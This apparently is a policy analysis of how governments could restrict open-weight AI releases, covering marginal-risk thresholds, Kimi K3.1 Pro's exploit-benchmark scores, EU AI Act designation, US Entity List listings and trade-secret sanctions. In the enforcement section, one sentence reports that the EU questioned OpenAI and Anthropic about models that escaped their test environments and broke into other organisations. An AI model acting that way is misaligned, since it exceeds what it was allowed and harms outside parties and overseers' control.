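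### Marginal risk

An open-weight model's marginal risk is the harm its release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Dries Buytaert's first condition for blocking a release is that it make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, which is a test of marginal risk. A model that scores high on a hacking test may add very little risk if an equally good one has been available for months.

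Whether an open-weight model crosses the threshold then depends on which existing tools it is compared with. UK AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. In 2025 open-weight models had trailed closed models by six to ten months. If the baseline is the best closed model, an open-weight model that is months behind would not count as adding risk, so the threshold would never apply to it.

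That baseline is too generous. Anthropic can refuse a request and close an account, but nobody can do this to a person running V4-Pro at home. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public cannot use them in that form. So the headline finding that K3 is significantly below the frontier doesn't settle its marginal risk. K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on both tests, which is the more relevant comparison. The release did give attackers some added capability, although the evaluators rated K3 as a threat only to small, weakly defended networks, and only when someone directs the model and gives it initial access.

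A baseline of open-weight models rises over time. If each release is allowed to be slightly more capable than the last, a series of small, acceptable increases can add up to a large one. A government could limit this by fixing the baseline for a year at a time, or by adding an absolute ceiling that applies regardless of what other models are available.

Widespread catastrophic misuse has not happened, but Özcan and colleagues argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, since nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released. This is a good reason to act on capability tests before anyone has caused harm, but it doesn't establish how high officials should set the threshold.

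### Which side of the line is Kimi K3.1 Pro on?

Moonshot's next release shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model, announced on 23 October 2026, as Kimi K3 with substantially more training after pretraining. During that training, its ability to exploit software flaws kept rising. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot traced this rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

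Moonshot then tested the effect of the removal on its own benchmark, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash 85.7%.

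| Possible line | Kimi K3 (33.3%) | K3.1 Pro without the removal (90.5%) | K3.1 Pro as released (81%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves more than half the tasks | Below | Above | Above |
| Solves more than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (85.7%) | Below | Above | Below |
| Solves more than twice as many as Kimi K3 | Below | Above | Above |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solves well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor. The removal brings K3.1 Pro below only one of these thresholds, the one that compares it with another open-weight model. Moonshot's stated aim is close to that threshold. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company does not want to release weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". But Moonshot compares its model with closed models that have been public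 for at least three months, which is a more generous baseline.

Leaving some security data out of a very large training run barely changes the number of operations, so a developer facing only a compute threshold has no reason to do it. A threshold set at half the tasks would be little better, because the model crosses it with or without that data. If the government wants developers to leave out such data, as Moonshot did, it has to set the threshold at a level where doing so keeps the model below it.

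Even on the favourable line, DeepSeek's model is less than 5 points ahead. If the benchmark had 100 tasks, the uncertainty on a score of 81% would be about 8 points either way. Moonshot also ran the test itself. Outsiders can test the released model once they have its weights, but only Moonshot has the version that scored 90.5%, so nobody else can check how much the removal achieved. An official could treat these figures as a reason to look more closely, but should not base a penalty or an exemption on them.

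### A criterion that an official could apply

A workable rule for cyber risk might be that a model crosses the threshold if, with its refusals removed and up to 100 million tokens per attempt, it completes a named attack exercise significantly more often than any open-weight model available on 1 January of that year. A rule for biological risk could have the same form but would need a different test.

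The rule has to specify the test and its conditions, because changing the token limit alone can change the result. The evaluators could publish a practice version for developers and keep a secret version of similar difficulty for the official measurement. A developer could then estimate how its model compared with the threshold without being able to train on the secret version's answers.

The threshold also has to include a margin of error. About 100 attempts would measure a success rate to within 10 percentage points either way, and would use up to 10 billion tokens. Officials would still have to decide what to do with a model whose range includes the threshold. Unlike a release, a delay can be reversed, so it would make sense to ask for a short delay when the result is uncertain, and to impose a penalty only when the whole range is above the threshold.

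The deadline could follow Moonshot's existing practice. Moonshot offered K3 through its own service 11 days before it planned to release the weights. It announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, 12 days later. UK AISI and CAISI needed only seven days to test K3, so a similar deadline would leave the developer a few days to review the findings and respond. The developer might show that a hosting fault had distorted a score, or that the model had found the answers online. The deadline should also bind the government. If officials withhold the results, as they did with DeepSeek-R1, the developer should be free to publish without a penalty.

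A developer could cut this testing period short by publishing the weights on the first day. The rule would have to deter this, for example by letting officials act on a provisional result if the developer gave them no time to test.

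## Designation under the EU AI Act

The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models, including open-weight ones. These duties are regulation rather than sanctions, because a developer that meets them may keep selling. A company that the US Treasury has blocked must get off the sanctions list before it can regain its American customers, even if it tests its models more carefully.

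### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such capabilities are hard to measure directly, so the Act presumes them for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

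The threshold applies to the cumulative computation used to train a model. Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, this total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by moving computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. The second condition is important for open weights. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights only 11 days after announcing the model, so if the two weeks had started at the announcement, the notification could have arrived after the release. But a developer chooses its model's size and training data in advance, so it will usually know well before a training run ends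 that the run will pass 10^25.

A provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficiently substantiated, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. If K3's training passed 10^25 FLOP, as seems likely, Moonshot could cite the British and American finding that K3's cyber capabilities were significantly below the frontier. But that finding does not cover biology or loss of control.

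As the best models improve, more developers will be able to make this argument, because a growing share of models above the 10^25 threshold will fall well short of the best models. The Commission has to update the threshold when the state of the art requires it, but the official text of 27 July 2026 still had the original figure.

The Commission can also designate a model itself. It may do so when it learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody has notified. It may also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For this it uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

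- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or the cost, time or energy that training took
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
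- the number of registered end users

The two criteria on users suit closed models better. People can download weights from a hub without registering with the developer, so thousands of European companies could run a model whose developer has hardly any registered European customers. For an open-weight model, the Commission would probably have to rely on capability. Designation based on capability suits a model like Kimi K2 Thinking, which was highly capable for its training compute.

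A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, and every six months after that. The provider must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. The release of much stronger models might be one such reason.

### What an open-weight developer loses

All providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, and providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Developers who publish under a free and open-source licence are normally exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative. If the model poses systemic risk, they lose both exemptions and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, take on the additional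 duties for such models.

Losing the open-source exemption may make little difference to some open-weight developers, because a model with public weights does not necessarily have a free and open-source licence. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence as a typical reason to deny the exemption. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires large hosts to obtain one, so K3 would probably not qualify at any level of compute. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

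A provider of a systemic-risk model has four further duties, which The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) summarises:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the Commission
- protect the model against theft and misuse with adequate cybersecurity

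These duties are harder to apply to open weights. Protecting the weights from theft serves no purpose once anyone can download them. A closed developer can look for incidents in its own logs, but an open-weight developer will usually have to learn of them from others. It also has to do almost all of its mitigation before release, for example by removing dangerous training data, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, or by not publishing the weights at all. The Act does not forbid publication, but a developer that cannot show how it reduced the risk of releasing a dangerous model would struggle to meet the second duty.

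### A foreign developer that uses a public hub

Suppose a company in Singapore with no European office trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and posts the weights on Hugging Face for free. The Act still applies to the company if it has placed the model on the EU market, because the Commission's powers do not depend on where a company is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

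Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. According to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an annotated copy of the Act's text, making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. The guidelines give uploading a model to a public hub for direct download as an example of placing it on the market. A university group could perhaps argue that a free upload isn't commercial, but that would be hard for a company that sells API access to the same model.

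The Singapore company is then the provider, because it developed the model and released it under its own name. Hugging Face does not become the provider by storing the file.

The company could instead state in its licence that nobody may distribute or use the model in the EU. If the exclusion is clear and unequivocal, the guidelines shift the duties to whoever builds the model into an AI system and puts that system on the EU market. A small firm in Lyon that ignored the licence and sold a chatbot based on the model would become the model's provider. It would have to give the Commission evaluations of a model it did not train, without access to the training data or the people who know how the model works. This gives European firms a strong reason to avoid such models, but it does little to stop people in the EU from downloading the weights for private use.

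The guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original training compute of a systemic-risk model, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 operations, about 3.3 × 10^24.

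For K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, the usual formula gives the amount of further training this would take:

3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 5.3 trillion tokens

That is about a third of the text Moonshot used to train K2, and ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that amount. Nearly every company that adapts an open model for its own customers therefore falls below the threshold, which seems sensible. But so does the most worrying kind of modification, removing a model's safeguards, which takes far less than a third of the training compute. Since the test is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that removing the safeguards significantly changed the model's systemic risk, but it would have to find the person who did it.

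### Fines and market measures

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Two invented developers show how the ceiling works:

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
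|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. This particularly affects open-weight developers, since a company that gives its model away can have many users but little revenue.

A provider can also be fined for ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model or failing to take a measure the Commission has requested. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, those measures include complying with the Act, reducing a serious systemic risk, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments.

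Withdrawal is the measure closest to a sanction because it takes a product off the market, but it applies to only one model in one market. The provider keeps its property and can still sell its other models in the EU and deal with European banks and suppliers. How much withdrawal achieves once people have copies of the model is a separate question.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out its procedural rules, adds a power that could matter more for open weights. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The ordinary route to a fine is too slow to stop a release, since a provider gets at least 21 days just to answer the preliminary findings. An interim order could arrive in time, but it requires both a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach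 of the Act. A developer that had properly notified, tested and documented a dangerous model might not appear to be in breach.

The same rules let the Commission demand access to weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including access equal to or greater than that of the provider's own employees. The Commission needs such an order for weights only when they are unpublished. It could, for example, ask for the version of K3.1 Pro that Moonshot trained without removing the security material. Moonshot could object that the Act excludes models used only for research before they reach the market.

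### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about the duties specific to such models. Mätzler, a partner in a firm that represents AI providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

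More than 30 providers received requests, but the Commission did not publish the full list. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as recipients. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) instead reports that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, and that the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one. If Cornelißen is right, the recipients may well include some Chinese open-weight developers, but this is a guess.

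The Commission's best-known inquiries concern closed models. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open in December or January, though the Commission says it is still assessing the replies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, since it exempts research before a model reaches the market. An open-weight developer could use this defence for a model it is still training but not for one it has published, and even then the defence is hard to reconcile with the duty to notify the Commission before training ends.

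The Commission has not publicly announced a fine, a recall or a formal proceeding against an open-weight developer. It is also not publicly known which of these developers have notified the Commission of a model. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade-secret protection, which would help identify them.

The code of practice is a voluntary document that providers can use to show compliance. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the French developer Mistral signed it, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. All three have released open-weight models. The article names no Chinese signatory, but it lists only some of the companies that signed. Meta's refusal is not itself a breach, because providers may show compliance by other means.

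The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It left the 10^25 presumption and the designation procedure in place. It also added a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban affects open releases because a provider can breach it by releasing a system without reasonable safeguards. According to a recital to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which mentions open-source releases, what counts as a reasonable correction after misuse depends partly on how the provider distributed the system.

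The AI Office has few people for this work. Soares puts its safety team at 38 and its regulation and compliance team at 34, and the Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Each member of the current safety team would have about three to eight models above 10^25 FLOP to monitor by the end of 2028, based on Kumar and Manning's forecast. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the new powers, wants the office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models. That would be a reasonable use of a small staff, but most of those models are closed, and an open-weight model a few months behind them in capability could get little scrutiny before its release.

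## Export blacklisting: the US Entity List

The US Entity List restricts what others may send to a listed company, whatever models it makes, whereas EU designation attaches duties to a particular model. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list under the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. A listing can make an open-weight developer's next model harder to train, but it has little legal effect on models already published.

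### How a company gets onto the list

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), to list a company, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This is a fairly low bar, because officials don't have to prove that the company broke a law and can act before the conduct they fear has happened.

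The November 2026 listing of Alibaba's subsidiary Apex is based entirely on risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS did not claim that any of the seven companies had diverted chips. Alibaba replied that Apex never diverted a restricted chip, but the listing could stand even if that is true.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* that the specific findings against Apex are unclear. Corporate records show that Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in June 2024, and customs records show that Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. A person close to Alibaba called the payment a deposit, which cloud companies of this kind normally want from customers before buying chips.

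The standard is probably broad enough to cover the release of dangerous weights, although BIS has not used it that way. BIS can list a company for what it supplies as well as for what it buys. In September 2025 it listed two Chinese software companies, Shanghai Suochen and Hong Kong DEMX, for developing engineering software for key customers in China's military industry. In 2021 it listed the Israeli company NSO Group for supplying spyware that foreign governments used against journalists and officials. In both cases officials could identify particular customers. A developer that publishes weights makes them available to anyone, so officials would have to argue that publication itself harmed US interests. Capability test results would give them specific facts to cite.

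The End-User Review Committee decides which companies are on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, the State, Defense and Energy departments are members, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. Any of these departments can propose a company. The committee adds companies by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry. If four departments vote, three can add a developer, and any one of the four can block its removal. A department that loses a vote can appeal to more senior officials and ultimately to the President.

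BIS then publishes the listing as a final rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it do so without advance notice or public comment, so a developer may well learn of its listing when everyone else does. The September 2025 rule took effect four days before its publication date. It let goods already in transit continue under the old rules if the export was complete by 14 October.

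Each entry specifies which items need a licence and how officials will treat applications. Apex's entry covers all items subject to the regulations, with a presumption of denial, so officials will refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a good reason to grant it. The committee can also write narrower entries. It listed a Chinese remote-sensing institute for its connections to companies supporting China's high-altitude balloon programme, but allowed case-by-case review of licence applications for certain satellite data. It could similarly narrow an AI developer's entry, for example by allowing Americans to report security flaws in the developer's models.

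A listed company can ask the committee in writing to remove it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) that preparing a request takes 15 hours. That seems low, since the company has to persuade every department on the committee, perhaps without knowing what evidence they have. The company cannot appeal the committee's decision within the Commerce Department. The 2018 Act also exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency in court. Alibaba has promised to use every legal avenue against the Apex listing, but it may only be able to bring constitutional claims and argue that BIS exceeded its powers.

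### What people can no longer send

The licence requirement applies to exports from the United States, shipments between two other countries and transfers within one country. It covers goods, software and technology, where "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use something. An entry as broad as Apex's requires a licence even for an ordinary laptop.

Being added to the Entity List affects a Chinese developer's access to AI chips less than its access to everything else. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips already need a licence to go to China, whoever the buyer is. A listing makes refusal likely. It also extends the licence requirement to things that many Chinese companies can buy freely, such as ordinary servers, commercial software and private engineering help.

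Foreign-made products can fall under the rules too. Most goods going to China do if controlled American parts or software make up more than 25% of their value. BIS also adds a "footnote 4" to some entries, which extends the licence requirement to foreign products made with certain American technology, software or equipment. It did this in September 2025 to Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and Sino IC Technology, which are involved in producing high-performance chips for uses that include AI. A Taiwanese factory that uses American equipment could therefore need a US licence to send chips to either company. Without the footnote, a listed company can still buy some foreign products of this kind, though separate rules cover the most advanced chips.

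The Entity List does not freeze a listed developer's property. It also does not stop an American customer from paying the developer, because a payment is not an item under US export rules.

### Why published weights fall outside the rules

The regulations exclude published software and technology. Software counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution, for example on a website that anyone can visit. People can then send it to anyone without a licence, including a company on the Entity List, though some encryption software is an exception.

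The exclusion helps listed developers as well as their users. A listing can cut Z.ai off from Nvidia's chips and from proprietary software, but the company can still use anything American developers publish, including open-weight models, research papers and PyTorch, the free software used for much of the world's model training.

Whether a model counts as published could depend on its licence. Most open-weight licences let people pass on copies. A developer might use a licence that bans distribution in the EU to avoid duties under the AI Act. Such a licence restricts further distribution on its face, so a lawyer might doubt that the exclusion for published models applies. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is less of a problem because it limits who may sell access to the model rather than who may copy it.

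Weights that a developer keeps private do not get this exclusion. The AI Diffusion Framework set licensing rules for some of these weights, but BIS never enforced the rules and formally removed them in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. An American lab would still need a licence to send its private weights to a listed company, just as it would for other unpublished software.

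### Does a listing cut off American users?

Axios claims that a listing would cut off US access, which is about right if that means the labs' access to American technology. But the article is about a possible ban on Chinese models, so most readers will take it to mean Americans' access to the models.

An American does not need a licence under the Entity List to download a listed developer's model. The licence requirement applies when the listed company is the buyer, recipient or end user of an item, and a developer receives nothing when an American downloads its model. BIS licenses exports, so there is no licence to apply for.

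The legal risk begins when an American sends something back to the developer. The table applies the general rules to a developer whose Entity List entry covers all items, but a real case would depend on the details.

| What an American company does | What the listed developer receives | Likely position under the Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the weights and runs them | Nothing | No licence needed |
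| Pays a licence fee | Money | No licence needed |
| Posts a bug report or a fix on a public page | Published information or software | No licence needed |
| Emails the developer a private fix | Unpublished software or technology | Licence probably needed |
| Works with the developer to make the model run faster | Unpublished code and engineering advice | Licence probably needed |
| Sends its own private code to the developer's API | The code | Licence may be needed |
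| Rents the developer computing power | Use of chips that stay where they are | Usually no licence for the rental itself, but software or technical help may need one |

A bug report that says only "The model crashes on long documents" probably contains no controlled technology, but a detailed private diagnosis with corrected code probably does. The same diagnosis posted on a public forum counts as published. After the Commerce Department listed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019, it issued a temporary licence that, among other things, let people tell Huawei about security flaws in its products. The licence would have been unnecessary for such reports if they had clearly been outside the rules.

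Technical support is risky for a similar reason. An American bank that asks a listed developer for help may have to send it logs, configuration files or parts of the bank's own software. If the bank instead hires an American firm that knows the model, nothing goes to the developer. Every request to the developer's API raises the same problem, since a programmer who pastes in unpublished code sends that code to the developer. Using a listed developer's paid services therefore carries more legal risk than using its free weights.

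An American cloud company can host a listed developer's published model and pay for the right to do so. But a large model usually needs a lot of tuning to run well on particular chips, and the host's engineers would normally discuss this with the developer. Under a listing, they could receive advice but would need to be very careful about what they sent back.

BIS has long treated the rental of computing power as a service rather than an export of chips. The rule of 19 November closes part of this gap by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It applies whether or not the customer is on the Entity List. Under the rule, foreigners involved in evasion, potentially including overseas cloud companies, may also be added to the list.

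Companies may also avoid dealings that the law allows. Unintended export violations can bring civil penalties, and wilful ones can bring up to 20 years in prison. A compliance department may well tell engineers to use another model rather than work out which dealings are legal. American engineers similarly held back from international standards work because they were unsure what they could share with Huawei's staff, and in 2020 the Commerce Department wrote a rule to bring them back.

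Governments can add to this caution. Faisal (2026), in *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*, reports that after the November listings Malaysia arranged to advise every data-centre operator in the country not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The Entity List itself does not require these restrictions. But Malaysia was responding to suspected chip smuggling, so its advice is only indirect evidence about how companies would treat a listed developer's models.

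One of Axios's sources expected that procurement rules, Entity List threats and public pressure on American companies would take effect more slowly than a ban but last longer. Some companies would probably drop a listed developer's models, but Hugging Face's open use of GLM 5.2 suggests that a listing is far from certain to have that effect.

### DeepSeek: approved but not listed

The committee approved DeepSeek's listing in 2025, along with those of the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, according to *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*, a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail in June 2026. The Commerce Department had not published the listings by then and had added no one to the list since October 2025. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the longest gap in more than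 a decade. Committee approval normally leads to a listing, as Stan notes, but diplomatic concerns held this one up.

Speaking to Reuters in 2025, a senior State Department official accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services and of trying to use shell companies in South-East Asia to get restricted chips. Neither accusation concerns the release of weights. In 2026, after the vote, Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek of distilling its Claude models.

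The committee's approval does not bind exporters unless the listing is published. Until then, an American supplier can still sell DeepSeek an ordinary server if no other rule forbids it, and DeepSeek cannot ask to be removed from the list because it has not been added. Suppliers can learn about DeepSeek from the news, but one of Reuters' sources was more worried about lesser-known companies awaiting publication, because American suppliers may not know what those companies do.

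DeepSeek was not among the seven companies that BIS listed in November 2026, and there was no public sign by early December that it had been listed.

### Subsidiaries and the 50% rule

An entry normally covers only the companies it names. If BIS lists a developer but not its subsidiary in Singapore, a supplier can usually sell to the subsidiary as before. The supplier still needs a licence if the goods will go on to the listed parent, but it may have no easy way to find out whether they will.

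In September 2025, BIS tried to close this gap with what DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) calls the 50% Affiliates Rule. The rule automatically extends a listing to any company in which listed companies together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. For example, if a listed AI developer owns 30% of a Singapore cloud company and a listed chipmaker owns 25%, the rule covers the cloud company because their combined stake is 55%. If the chipmaker were not listed, only the developer's 30% would count, and the rule would not cover the cloud company.

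BIS suspended the rule for one year in November 2025 and has since extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Until then, officials have to list a developer's subsidiaries one by one to cover them, and the developer can set up a new subsidiary faster than the committee can list it.

Even if the rule returns, the Apex listing will not extend to Alibaba, because the rule applies a listing to the companies a listed company owns, not to its owners. The rule would cover Alibaba's Qwen developers only if BIS listed Alibaba or another company that owned at least half of the business they work for.

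## Financial sanctions on model developers

An American company can pay a developer on the Entity List, but not one that the Treasury has blocked. As of early December 2026, the Treasury is not known to have blocked any open-weight developer. In October, however, it blocked a start-up whose founder had stolen trade secrets from Google, along with one of the start-up's investors.

### How blocking works

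Most US financial sanctions begin when the President declares a national emergency over a foreign threat. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) then lets the President restrict dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have "any interest" (*WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM*, D.C. Cir. 2003). An executive order sets out who qualifies for sanctions, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) names the companies that do. American banks must then freeze any money they hold for a named company, which still owns the money but cannot use it. Americans may not pay the company, sell to it or accept its services.

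Executive Order 13694, from 2015, lets the Treasury block foreign companies that knowingly exploit trade secrets stolen by hacking or similar means, if the theft seriously threatens national security or the economy. It does not cover publishing dangerous model weights. A President who wanted to sanction developers for that would probably have to declare a new emergency, and could write a risk threshold into the new order.

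Blocking also comes with a 50% rule. The Treasury's rule is in force, while the Commerce Department has suspended its similar one. If OFAC blocked Moonshot, the block would cover a wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore on the same day. Moving shares to a relative to avoid the block would be risky. *OFAC issues new Sanctions Advisory on sham transactions and sanctions evasion* (Grigg, Crosby and López-Casero, 2026) lists family intermediaries and transfers close to a designation date among OFAC's warning signs of evasion.

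OFAC can issue a general licence, which permits a class of otherwise prohibited transactions without individual applications. It often does this to give companies time to end their dealings with a newly blocked party.

Civil liability is strict, so OFAC can fine a company that did not know it was dealing with a blocked party. Under the Treasury rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, the maximum is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A firm that paid a blocked developer $1,000 for API access could owe $377,700, and a cloud company that paid $3 million could owe $6 million. OFAC set the $377,700 figure in 2025, and it still applies because a government shutdown interrupted the inflation data needed to raise it, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*. Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by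 up to $1 million in fines and 20 years in prison.

OFAC usually settles for much less than the statutory maximum. But in June 2025 it fined the Silicon Valley venture firm GVA Capital the full amount, about $216 million, for knowingly managing a sanctioned Russian oligarch's investments (Paul, Weiss, *OFAC Imposes $216 Million Penalty on Silicon Valley Venture Capital Firm*, 2025).

### The trade-secrets statute

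The U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023) uses the blocking power in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), but sets out the ground for sanctions in its own text. The President must report to Congress at least once a year on foreigners who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. The theft must have happened on or after 5 January 2023, and must be reasonably likely to cause, or have materially contributed to, a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy or the economy.

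"Knowingly" includes cases in which the company should have known. A company that gave significant financial, material or technological support to the theft also qualifies, and the statute does not mention knowledge for supporters. The report must also cover the chief executive and directors of a thief or supporter, and any companies it owns or controls.

The President then has to impose at least five of twelve measures on each company in the report. These include blocking, which is optional for companies but compulsory for individuals, and a place on the Entity List. Others stop bank transfers, large loans to the company, American investment in it or government purchases from it, or bar its executives from the country. If the President chose an Entity List entry, a purchasing ban, visa bans and two limits on loans, American hosts could still pay the developer. Customers therefore learn little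 from news that the government has sanctioned a developer under PAIPA until they know which measures the President chose.

The President may waive the sanctions in the national interest, and the statute expires on 5 January 2030.

Before the statute was first used, Morgan Lewis' *US Intellectual Property Based Sanctions Could Be Imminent* asked how much proof of theft the government would need and whether a court would have to find theft first. The statute does not require a court finding. The State Department made the first designations on 24 February 2026, naming a Russian, Sergey Zelenyuk, and two companies over secrets stolen from an American firm, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

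### The October 2026 designations

The second set, on 19 October, concerned Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Ding founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology in 2023 and promoted it as able to reproduce Google's AI computing infrastructure for use in China. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) gives the State Department's ground for each of the five entities:

| Entity | What it is | Ground |
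|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Zhisuan Technology | Ding's start-up | Knowingly took part in or benefited from the theft |
| Qiji Chuangtan Beijing Investment Management, known as MiraclePlus | Start-up incubator and venture capital firm | Gave financial or other support connected to the theft |
| Beijing Qiji Chuangtan Phase I Venture Capital Center | Fund that MiraclePlus manages | Ownership or control link to MiraclePlus |
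| Beijing Qiji Chuangtan Phase II Venture Capital Center | Fund that MiraclePlus manages | Ownership or control link to MiraclePlus |
| Beijing Qiji Chuangtan Zhiyuan Enterprise Management Center | Company that the Phase I fund wholly owns | Ownership or control link to MiraclePlus |

The government had unusually good evidence of theft. In January a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets, after prosecutors alleged that Ding had uploaded more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and systems. The jury also convicted Ding of economic espionage, but in August the judge overturned those counts because the judge found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that Ding received 12 months in prison and that the Justice Department is appealing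 the espionage ruling.

The notice from OFAC lists five measures, the legal minimum:

- blocking of property, and a ban on all transactions except the importation of goods
- a ban on loans from US financial institutions above $10 million in any 12 months
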